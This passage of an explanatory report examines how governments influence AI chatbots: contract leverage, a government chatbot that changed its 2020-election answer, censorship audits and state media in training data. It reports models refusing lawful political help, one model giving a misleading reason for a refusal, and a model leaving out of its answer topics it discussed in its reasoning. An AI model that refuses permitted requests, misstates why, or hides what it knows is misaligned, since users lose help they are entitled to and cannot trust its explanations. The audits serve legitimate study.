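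The courts were judging different measures under different laws, but they also disagreed about the government's motives. The worry that a model might refuse a request at a critical moment has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, until Anthropic resolved the problem. According to Lin's order, however, the two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the department used Claude.

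Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. The government had also appealed against Lin's earlier, temporary order in the California case, according to Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit (2026).

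### Leverage over suppliers

The government could make the same threats to a company over its chatbot's answers about an election, though Anthropic's two restrictions had nothing to do with voters' questions and nobody accused it of refusing to flatter the president. The figures in the dispute suggest how strong those threats would be. The military agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Reuters reports that Anthropic, a party to the lawsuit, estimated its losses from the designation in the billions of dollars. If that estimate is even roughly right, the losses were ten or more times the value of the contract.

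Most of that leverage comes from threatening the supplier's business with its other customers. A company can choose to give up one government contract, but it is much harder to lose every customer that sells to the military, since many large companies do. If both rulings stand, the government can keep Claude out of the department's systems, even when a contractor would supply it, but cannot order contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic. That would remove much of the leverage.

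Competition among suppliers helps a government that wants a compliant assistant, because it needs only one willing company. In Besley and Prat's model, competition protects the public because a government has to silence every outlet to suppress a story. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Montesinos also had a choice of sellers when he bought votes in Peru's Congress.

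Purchasing is therefore a good way to get a favourable assistant for government offices, but a poor way to control what the public reads, because a supplier that loses its contracts can still offer the public an independent chatbot. To change the answers most voters see, the government would have to make the large suppliers so afraid of losing its business that they became more careful with their public versions too. Lin's order lists a chilling effect on speech among the consequences of the government's actions, but only a comparison of answers from before and after February 2026 could show whether any company changed its model's political answers.

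The dispute also shows the limits of the government's leverage. Anthropic refused despite the threats, yet the government kept pursuing its products, and Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". A company with one of the best models has some power over its buyer, far more than a smaller supplier with a replaceable product. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a supply chain risk. This uncertainty encourages companies to avoid anything that might qualify.

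### America.gov

A government that runs its own assistant can change what the public sees without having to persuade a supplier. On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the congressional elections, President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that helps people find federal information and services. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes the chatbot's first two days.

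Users soon asked it about Trump's false claim that he had won the 2020 election. On the first day it replied that official federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome, and that Joe Biden had won. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which analysed its early answers, found that they generally followed government records even where the records contradicted the administration. Democratic politicians shared the answers with delight.

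The next day, the chatbot refused to answer the same question about fraud, saying, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." But it still contradicted the president on other subjects. When asked whether the country had its worst inflation ever under Biden, it said that official price data did not support the claim.

The reason the answer changed is unknown. The White House did not immediately comment, and told the American media only that it would keep updating the service to provide accurate information. The speed of the change and the wording of the refusal suggest that somebody added a filter or a line to the system prompt, since retraining a model usually takes longer. But a chatbot can also give different answers to the same question, and even if somebody added a rule, it would still be unclear who ordered it or why.

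An official in charge of a website for passports and benefits might well decide, after a day of screenshots circulating, that it should stay out of politics, without meaning to protect Trump. If that was the reason, the chatbot should also have refused questions about 2016 and 2024, elections that Trump undisputedly won. If it discussed those freely but not 2020, the rule would look like protection for the president. The inflation answer is evidence against a general instruction to agree with him, but not against a narrow rule about the 2020 election, the subject that embarrassed him most.

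A refusal to discuss elections can also favor one side, even if it applies to everyone. Federal records show that Biden won in 2020. A user who sees the chatbot call whether he won "political commentary" may conclude that the result is a matter of opinion, which helps the person disputing it more than anyone else.

The refusal probably changed few votes. Most Americans had formed a view of the 2020 election years earlier, and they could ask another chatbot or look up the result. Journalists noticed the change within a day, partly because so many people were testing a new service that the president himself had promoted. Later changes on less famous subjects might go unnoticed. If the chatbot became the usual way to apply for benefits, it would also reach people who never read political news, and an omission about, say, cuts to those benefits would be harder to detect.

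### Assistants in other countries

Britain's Government Digital Service began testing GOV.UK Chat in 2023. The assistant uses a commercial language model and bases its answers on pages from the government's website. In the first pilot, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the service concluded they were not accurate enough for an official site.

Restricting an assistant to official pages reduces invented answers and makes errors easier to trace, but it also means that its answers about the government rely only on what the government publishes. GOV.UK carries ministers' press releases as well as guidance on tax and visas, so someone has to decide which pages the assistant may use. If it could use a press release about new hospitals but not a newspaper's count of how many had opened, its answer would be accurate and sourced but would still help the incumbent, even if nobody had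 told the assistant to slant it. Limiting the assistant to practical guidance avoids most of this problem.

Albania's assistant, Diella, has had a more political role. The government developed it with Microsoft and put it on the state's online services portal in January 2025, where it helped people obtain official documents. In September Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Albania has a long record of procurement scandals, so the announcement was useful to Rama whether or not the system worked. An assistant can evidently help an incumbent by making the government look modern and honest, even if it gives no slanted answers. Voters could judge the promise only if outsiders could check how Diella assessed the bids and who could overrule it.

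The *Financial Times* reported in May 2024 that a research institute under the Cyberspace Administration of China had built a model trained partly on Xi Jinping's political doctrine. The model could answer questions, draft reports and translate, and its first users were at a research centre under the same agency. This is the fullest form of direct control, because the state chose the training text as well as the instructions. But the Chinese government has little need to get the public to use such a model as long as every licensed commercial chatbot has to uphold the same official values.

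## Audits of how models answer political questions

Researchers can check whether licensed chatbots uphold official values by asking them questions the government doesn't want answered. A model's responses vary partly at random, so a single response is weak evidence. A model that refuses a question 30% of the time still has about a one-in-six chance of answering it five times in a row.

### What auditors count

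Suppose a government promised 40 new hospitals and opened 12, and a voter asks a chatbot whether it kept its promise. The answer can protect the government in three ways:

- **Refusal.** The chatbot declines to discuss the subject.
- **Omission.** It describes the building programme but leaves out how many hospitals have opened.
- **Falsehood.** It reports that all 40 are open.

Refusals are easier to count than omissions or falsehoods because most contain stock phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". An auditor must decide what a complete answer would include before counting omissions, and needs a reliable record of the facts to count falsehoods.

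### Chinese and foreign models compared

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events the government had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from blocked pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia. The questions cover subjects such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and mass detentions in Xinjiang. Each model received every question in 100 separate conversations, except Baidu's Ernie Bot, which completed fewer.

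| Model | Year | Share of questions refused, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five foreign models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 3% |

Every Chinese model refused more often than every foreign one, but the foreign models came from only two companies, OpenAI and Meta. The scoring rule also counts short answers containing phrases such as "I do not know" as refusals, so some refusals may reflect a lack of knowledge. Among the foreign models, an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 had the highest refusal rate.

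Pan and Xu used answer length as a rough sign of omission. The Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals, although GPT-4o's unusually long answers account for much of that difference.

The researchers counted an answer as false if it missed the main point, such as a description of the journalist Gao Yu that did not mention her arrest. DeepSeek gave false answers in about 22% of cases and the GPT models in 6% to 10%. BaiChuan's rate was only about 8%, but it had fewer chances to be wrong because it refused most questions. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Such an answer could come from censorship or from a model guessing with little information.

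Government rules are only one possible reason for the gap in refusals. Chinese developers may train on more Chinese text, from which censors have removed much of what these questions ask about. If this explained the whole gap, Chinese models should answer far more freely in English. They refused less in English, but the drop was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. This comparison is not decisive, because a model can use what it learned in one language when it answers in another.

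The gap might also arise because Chinese developers have less computing power, or customers who want different things. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, such as who Xi Jinping is or what China's Charity Law says. The gap was much smaller on these, so a general lack of ability cannot explain the gap on sensitive questions. Censored training text could still explain part of it, since the missing text would be about those sensitive subjects.

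They also compared release dates. ChatGLM refused least often of the four Chinese models, and it was the only one tested in a version released before the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. But this is only one model, and its academic origins might explain its low refusal rate just as well.

Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. The results are also becoming outdated, since seven of the nine models date from 2023.

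### The same request in different countries

Liu and colleagues asked newer Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The versions of each request differed only in the city names and the word for the government. When asked in English, the models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels for the same petition in Chinese cities.

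Four American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Extra caution about China therefore does not by itself show that a developer was following Chinese rules.

The requests also differed in whether they supported the government and whether they involved organising other people. The Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over all three settings, were:

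| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Express an opinion | 24% | 42% |
| Organise others | 54% | 66% |

Whether a request involved organising affected refusals more than whether it opposed the government, and the models often refused to help even the government's own supporters mobilise. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors removed calls to collective action more readily than criticism. But supporters still got help more often than critics, by 12 to 18 percentage points. In a competitive election, that gap in access to a free campaign assistant could give the ruling party a real advantage, at least where volunteers had no other model to use.

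When Liu and colleagues asked the four models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three correctly labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. The fourth declined to classify some. Confusing criticism with organising therefore does not explain why the models refused requests for criticism. One possible explanation is China's licensing test, which rewards developers whose models refuse too much.

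The same experiments also show how little a comparison of a handful of models can prove about differences between countries. On a separate set of harmful requests, the gap between the four Chinese and four American models was 18 points wider for political requests than for others. But about a quarter of the 70 possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produced a difference at least as large.

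### Slant without refusal

When Liu and colleagues repeated their requests in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. For instance, the models directed users to official channels or qualified their help so heavily that it was of little use. An auditor who counted only explicit refusals would have underestimated how often these models withheld help from Chinese speakers.

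Some omissions are easier to detect in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. Only 12 topics produced an error message or a blank. For another 72, or 11%, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. Neither happened with 20 harmless topics. Because the model had written about those 72 topics in its reasoning, a lack of knowledge does not explain why its answers left them out.

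Twelve refusals is a much lower rate than the 36% that Pan and Xu recorded for DeepSeek. Part of the difference is due to definitions, because Pan and Xu count a polite apology that names nothing as a refusal, while here it would be among the 72. But the two groups together make up only 13% of the topics, so the choice of questions and the version of the model probably mattered too.

Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated the result as the answer R1 should have produced. Words such as "transparency" and "objective" often appeared in V3's text but were missing from R1's. This is weaker evidence of censorship because V3 received reasoning instead of a question and may have reviewed it. That would explain why "suggestion" and "improve" were also among the missing words.

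Slant can grow while refusals decline. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine small open-weight models that handle images as well as text. They counted an answer as state-aligned if it advanced the official account, for instance by calling a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

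| Model | Released | Refusals | State-aligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

A search for refusal phrases would have found fewer than 5% of the state-aligned answers across the nine models. Guriev and Treisman's theory implies that a censor should welcome a shift from refusals to slanted answers, since users notice refusals more easily. But the shift could have happened without anyone planning it, because China's licensing test penalises needless refusals as well as forbidden content, and a developer can avoid both penalties with a fluent answer that follows the official line.

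These percentages depend on difficult judgements. Yang and colleagues used AI models to score the answers and checked a sample against three human experts, who often disagreed about which answers were slanted. The AI scorers missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts considered state-aligned, so the true rates are probably higher. The Qwen models also differ in size and design, and four small models from one company are too few to establish a trend for Chinese AI as a whole.

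The language of the question mattered about as much as the developer's country. Across all nine models, 16% of answers to Chinese prompts were state-aligned, compared with 6% of answers to English ones. The two non-Chinese models also gave more slanted answers in Chinese. This may be partly because both groups of developers trained on some of the same text.

### Home audiences in Russia and elsewhere

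Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tested whether companies in other countries also treat domestic politics more cautiously. For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, they asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported, and collected 156,486 answers. The 14 include Google's Gemini twice, once with its default safety filters and once with most of them switched off.

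Only 3.3% of all answers were refusals, but some models refused more often in certain languages or about people from certain countries. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and both had very high refusal rates in Russian. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former US president, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and offered a search link. China's DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about Chinese figures, and Gemini with its filters on refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

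Noels and colleagues conclude that providers mostly aim censorship at their home audiences. That describes these five systems well, but the refusals of many others had no clear home pattern. Gemini also shows that a company can be most cautious about politicians at home without a law like China's, perhaps because mistakes about them cause the most trouble.

Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but often omitted information. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model did not mention an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models included. Anything that most models left out therefore could not count as an omission, and most of the models were Western. On crimes, for example, the models reached 80% agreement for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures, so the evidence of omissions about China is thin.

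Comparisons between models also have to account for the prompt's effect. One test in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) used a Russian-language prompt that introduced a "Chinese patriot". Russia's GigaChat sided with China against Britain every time, but Meta's Llama 4 did so in about 90% of its answers, so GigaChat's result is weak evidence of Russian influence. Another limitation is that nearly all earlier bias audits covered commercial models with safety training, according to *Friend or Foe?* (2026), an audit of how open-weight models handle Russian disinformation.

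### Filters in the app and restrictions in the weights

A filter affects only the service that runs it, while a restriction in a model's weights (its parameters) comes with every copy of the model. Auditors can often tell the two apart by the signs below, the first three of which come from Noels and colleagues' classification.

| What the auditor sees | Likely source |
|---|---|
| An error message instead of an answer | Filter |
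| Identical wording in reply to many different questions | Filter with a prepared message |
| A refusal in the model's own varied wording | Post-training |
| The restriction remains when the auditor runs the published model | Weights |
| The restriction disappears on another company's servers | The original provider's service |

According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters in DeepSeek-R1's official app monitor questions and answers and can overwrite an answer about Tiananmen or Taiwan. Post-training has also made the model itself more cautious.

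It is less clear how much of the restriction comes from the model's weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers differed markedly from the other models' when it ran on DeepSeek's own service, but not when it ran on Amazon's cloud service. This suggests that much of the restriction was in DeepSeek's service, although the comparison could miss any slant that R1 shares with the other models. However, Yang and colleagues found slanted answers in open-weight models, where a provider's filter is an unlikely cause.

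An audit result therefore applies to a particular model accessed through a particular service. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) illustrates this with nonpolitical questions. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused none, but the researchers accessed it through an intermediary, and its developer's own service might have blocked some.

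Developers have removed some restrictions from R1's weights. One group retrained the model on factual answers to questions it had refused, while others removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship. *Six misconceptions* reports that both methods reduced political refusals and largely preserved the model's other abilities. However, a retrained model that refuses less often may still give the official account of subjects the new training did not cover, and the people who write the replacement answers decide what counts as factual.

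Filters matter more for elections because a government can have a rival's name added at the start of a campaign and removed after polling day. An audit of the published weights would not detect this. Even auditors who query a company's service directly can miss part of what users see. Pan and Xu collected answers through an API, which lets software query a model without the app. When they tried the services by hand, Ernie Bot sometimes suggested changing the topic and then erased the whole conversation.

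### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

Most of the companies whose models people use outside China and Russia are American, and their models also treat some governments more gently than others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

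The researchers asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive group and 14% about the permissive one. The Board gives separate rates for eight of the models:

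| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

A separate table on Taiwan contradicts some of these rates, apparently because several of its rows carry the wrong model's name.

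The two Gemini models come from the same company but behaved very differently, so a company's nationality or legal position cannot be the whole explanation. They also show that a developer can build a capable model without this gap in refusals. However, the Oversight Board used only two prompts, and its sample of ten places leaves much room for chance. It estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 27.

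Five other prompts asked for opinions about governments or for material that justified or satirised violence. The models refused these at almost the same rate for both groups, at 41% each for opinions and above 90% for violence. All the questions were in English and were sent through an API from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied to the user.

Some models gave misleading reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes saying that it would not write one about any political leader. But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who asked only about Xi would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

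The Board could not determine the cause. Local law is one possible cause, since Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the king. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused 48% of requests about Taiwan, which protects political criticism, compared with 8% for the other permissive places. A tendency to avoid topics sensitive to Beijing would fit that result better, whether the developer taught it deliberately or the model learned it from its training text.

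Concern for users' safety may be another cause. When models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive place, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. Training a model to keep users out of prison may also protect the government that would imprison them. That government benefits from its harsh laws even when it has never contacted the developer and the user lives in another country.

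### From answers to intent and votes

Asking a model more questions is unlikely to show who wanted a slanted answer, because an official's demand and a company lawyer's caution can produce the same refusal. System prompts, letters from regulators and guidelines for the people who rate answers would be better evidence. When these are secret, timing can help. If a chatbot's answers about one minister change the day after the minister complains, and its answers about other politicians do not, political pressure becomes a likely explanation. Researchers would have to repeat the same questions every few days and keep the answers to notice such a change, but most of the audits above tested models at only one point in time.

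These audits also do not compare a ruling party with its main challenger. The Oversight Board did not ask for flyers praising governments, so a model that refused to criticise the Turkish president might also have refused to promote him. Liu and colleagues came closer by comparing supporters with critics, but they did not compare parties competing for votes. A model that refuses to discuss any candidate could still help the better-known one, usually the incumbent, and measuring that effect requires evidence about voters.

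Auditors also choose questions that governments have reason to fear, so the refusal rates they report do not show how often ordinary users encounter censorship. In the financial test, eight Chinese models refused only 18 times in 23,736 attempts. The effect on an election depends on how many people ask a sensitive question and whether the answer changes how they vote. Suppose that 2 million voters use a chatbot, 5% of them ask about a scandal, and a third of the answers leave out the damaging part. About 33,000 people would receive a slanted answer. If 3% of them voted differently as a result, about 1,000 votes would change, which could decide a close local race but would be unlikely to decide a national one. Audits can estimate the share of answers that are slanted, but not how many voters ask about the scandal or how many change their vote because of the answer.

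## How state-controlled media reaches models through training data

The Oversight Board's test could not show why American models treat some governments more gently than others, but one possible cause is the text they are trained on. Osmonbekov (2026) reports growing evidence that American models also absorb Beijing's views, though public concern has centred on Chinese models such as DeepSeek. The most detailed evidence comes from six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trace state-coordinated media from the web into training data and on to chatbots' answers. No single study proves the connection, but several test an objection that an earlier one left open.

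### Government scripts in an open training set

Companies such as OpenAI keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues began with CulturaX, a public training set. It is built from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that many developers use. The Chinese part of CulturaX contains about 189 million documents.

The researchers compared these documents with two collections of state-coordinated media. One held about 531,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. More than 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the Chinese part) matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from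 3% to 24%, depending on the search term.

Overall, state-coordinated text is about 12 times as common as text from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which accounts for only 0.13% when matched in the same way. The researchers' summary, Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), gives a ratio of 41, but that figure counts only pages on Wikipedia's own site and leaves out copies elsewhere.

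Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. A developer who excluded every known government and news site would therefore keep 88% of the matching documents. The list of known sites is probably incomplete, so the true share from government and news sites may be somewhat higher than 12%.

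Most matching pages share only passages with a state article, but the overlap is unlikely to be coincidence. Two research assistants checked a sample of the weakest matches and judged that 86% and 95% of them, respectively, involved one text copying the other or both copying a common source. Some of the shared text could still be harmless stock phrasing, and a copied sentence about a party meeting carries less of the government's message than a whole article does. The larger uncertainty is whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic filter this text out before training.

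### Phrases that commercial models can complete

A language model can sometimes reproduce text that appeared often in its training data. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the models' endings closely matched the originals.

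The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. These rates are substantial because models can reproduce very little of their training data. One estimate for an older, smaller model is 1%.

The models had probably trained on the state phrases rather than guessed their endings, even though official language is full of formulas. The researchers looked up the opening words of the phrases in a sample of Chinese web pages. The opening had only one continuation in the sample for 6% of the state phrases, compared with 44% of the ordinary phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess. A model could still have learned a phrase from a foreign newspaper that quoted it critically, and being able to complete a phrase does not mean that the phrase affects the model's answers about politics.

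*Memorization Evidence* (2026), a page on the project's website, repeats the test with ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The newer models complete the state phrases at substantially higher rates. They also received different instructions and could write longer replies, which may explain some of the increase.

### Adding state text to a model

Waight and colleagues tested whether text from state-controlled media changes a model's answers by adding some to the training data of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose a version trained on very little Chinese and continued pretraining separate copies of it, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents. They then trained every version to answer questions, using the same English examples. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 trained without the extra documents.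 If the added text made no difference, each model would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The versions trained on 64,000 documents gave these answers when asked whether China is an autocracy:

| Text added to the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
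| General Chinese web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Other news from state-controlled media | No, it has a hybrid system |
| News scripted by the government | No, it is a democracy |

Any Chinese text might make a model friendlier to China, and all three sets did so to some extent. But the scripted articles had the largest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 produced the same pattern.

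One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that commercial models are trained on state text mixed with neutral and critical material, whereas this small model was given state text in concentrated form. The articles also came late in its training, when text tends to influence a model more. The experiment therefore shows that state text can change a model's answers, but not how much it changes a commercial model's. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, so post-training in the user's language may offset some of the slant.

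The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly more positive adjective counts the same as calling an autocracy a democracy. The same is true of the later comparisons.

The added text had a stronger effect on answers in Chinese than on answers in other languages. If commercial models learned from similar text, their answers about China should also be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Researchers can test this prediction without access to the training data.

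### The same question in two languages

In November 2023 Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language, and nine raters chose the more favourable answer without knowing which language it was originally in. For questions about China, the raters chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the model was not generally more favourable in Chinese.

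The researchers then tested more systems, using AI models as judges. The judges rated the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable in 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The larger models showed larger gaps. *Model Audit* (2026), another page on the project's website, reports a gap in the same direction for every newer commercial model tested, including GPT-5.5.

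This gap could exist without government scripts. Chinese writers may think better of their government than English-language writers do, or English-language writing may be unduly hostile, in which case the English answers are the slanted ones. In the Llama experiment, scripted news had more effect than general Chinese text, which partly answers the first objection. But general text also made the answers more favourable, so ordinary Chinese writing probably explains some of the gap. Censors have also influenced that writing by removing criticism.

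The gap is small compared with the effect of building a model under Chinese rules. When Waight and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o identical questions about China in the same language, DeepSeek gave the more favourable answer 99% of the time. A government apparently gains much more from regulating a developer than from having its media in a foreign developer's training data.

### Questions from real users

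Waight and colleagues had asked blunt questions, such as whether a named leader is a dictator. Ordinary users might phrase theirs in ways that produce less slant, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

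The slant is therefore not just a product of the researchers' wording. But WildChat's users may not be typical, because they agreed to share their conversations in return for free access. Users of the two Chinese sites also wrote their questions for other people, not for a chatbot.

WildChat also gives a rough idea of how often people ask about politics. An estimated 1.7% of about 123,000 Chinese-language conversations began with a request related to Chinese politics. In about half of these, users wanted ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a work document, and in about 30% they wanted information or an opinion. Few users would therefore encounter the slant directly, but other people can encounter it in the essays and documents ChatGPT writes.

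### Thirty-seven countries

If controlled media cause the slant, it should appear in other countries too. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. They asked two OpenAI and two Anthropic models about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with a press freedom index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

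The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the answer in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two languages were about even, or English was slightly more favourable. The lowest category of press freedom includes one-party states such as Vietnam, but also India, Pakistan and Turkey, which hold competitive elections.

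To check whether the languages themselves, rather than the countries' politics, explained the pattern, the researchers asked the models about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The pattern mostly disappeared. The original pattern held when they used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and for three of the four models when they used Chinese. Other measures of media freedom gave similar results.

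These checks cannot rule out every other difference between countries. Where people fear arrest for criticising the government online, for example, the web will contain little criticism even if the state writes no articles. Censorship and fear usually occur together, and 37 countries are too few to separate their effects. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* (2026) acknowledges that this result is only a correlation.

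*Cross-National Audit* (2026) repeats the comparison with newer models, including GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest, and adds China as a 38th country. Countries with less press freedom tended to get more favourable answers in their national language. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

The repeat's method differs from the original in two ways. First, it leaves out questions that a model refused. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its result covers only the subjects it would discuss. Second, a panel of six AI judges scored most of the newer models, and four of those judges were among the models tested. The pattern has evidently lasted into a newer generation of models, but the repeat adds little evidence about its cause.

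The results also do not show that models favour a ruling party over its challengers. About 84 of the questions for each country were about institutions such as courts, elections and the central government. The questions about leaders covered up to two incumbents and two opposition figures. Differences between countries were much smaller on these questions, especially for Claude. Praise for institutions can still help an incumbent. For example, a government accused of rigging an election benefits when a chatbot describes the country's elections as fair, even without mentioning the ruling party.

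### How an incumbent gains without controlling an AI company

When a government controls its domestic media, most of the text left online for web crawlers to collect is favourable to it. Funding adds to the imbalance, because state outlets do not depend on subscriptions and can leave their articles free for anyone to read or collect. Independent newspapers often need a paywall to survive, and some, such as the *New York Times*, are suing to stop AI companies from using their work without payment. They have good reason to protect their income, but the more they succeed, the larger the state's share of the remaining text may become.

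A government can influence a chatbot through training data without contacting the AI company or having legal power over it, so there is no contract, licence condition or official letter for a journalist to find. Readers of a government newspaper usually know who publishes it, but a chatbot can repeat the newspaper's account in a neutral tone without naming a source. The government would probably benefit less if voters knew this was happening, but they are unlikely to find out when even the developers may not know.

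Competition among AI companies offers little protection against slanted training data. Twenty companies that train on the same web archive can all share the same omissions, and the government pays none of them, unlike the government in Besley and Prat's model, which pays media outlets to suppress bad news. An independent company helps only if it finds better text or corrects the slant in post-training.

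This influence is also slow and imprecise. An article published today affects a model's parameters only after a developer trains on it, so a minister cannot use this route to suppress last week's scandal. The government also cannot control what the model learns from the text. Old text remains available after a government loses office, so a party that dominated the media for a decade could continue to benefit from favourable training text while in opposition, which would disadvantage the new incumbent.

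Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says in the UC San Diego statement that the findings are not evidence that AI companies wanted to please governments, or that governments controlled their media to influence chatbots. So far, the advantage looks like a by-product of media control that governments adopted for other reasons, but it can still help them stay in power.

### Why country-specific languages are most exposed

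Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. It matters whether a language is spoken mainly in one country because people elsewhere who share a language can write about a government from beyond its reach. A Nicaraguan newspaper that moves to Costa Rica still adds to the Spanish-language web, as do newspapers in Madrid and Mexico City, but few foreign newspapers publish in Georgian or Hungarian.

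An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a government's outlets and its domestic critics each publish 50,000 pages about national politics, and the government then forces half of the critics' pages offline.

| Pages from abroad in the same language | Government's share before | Government's share after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% |
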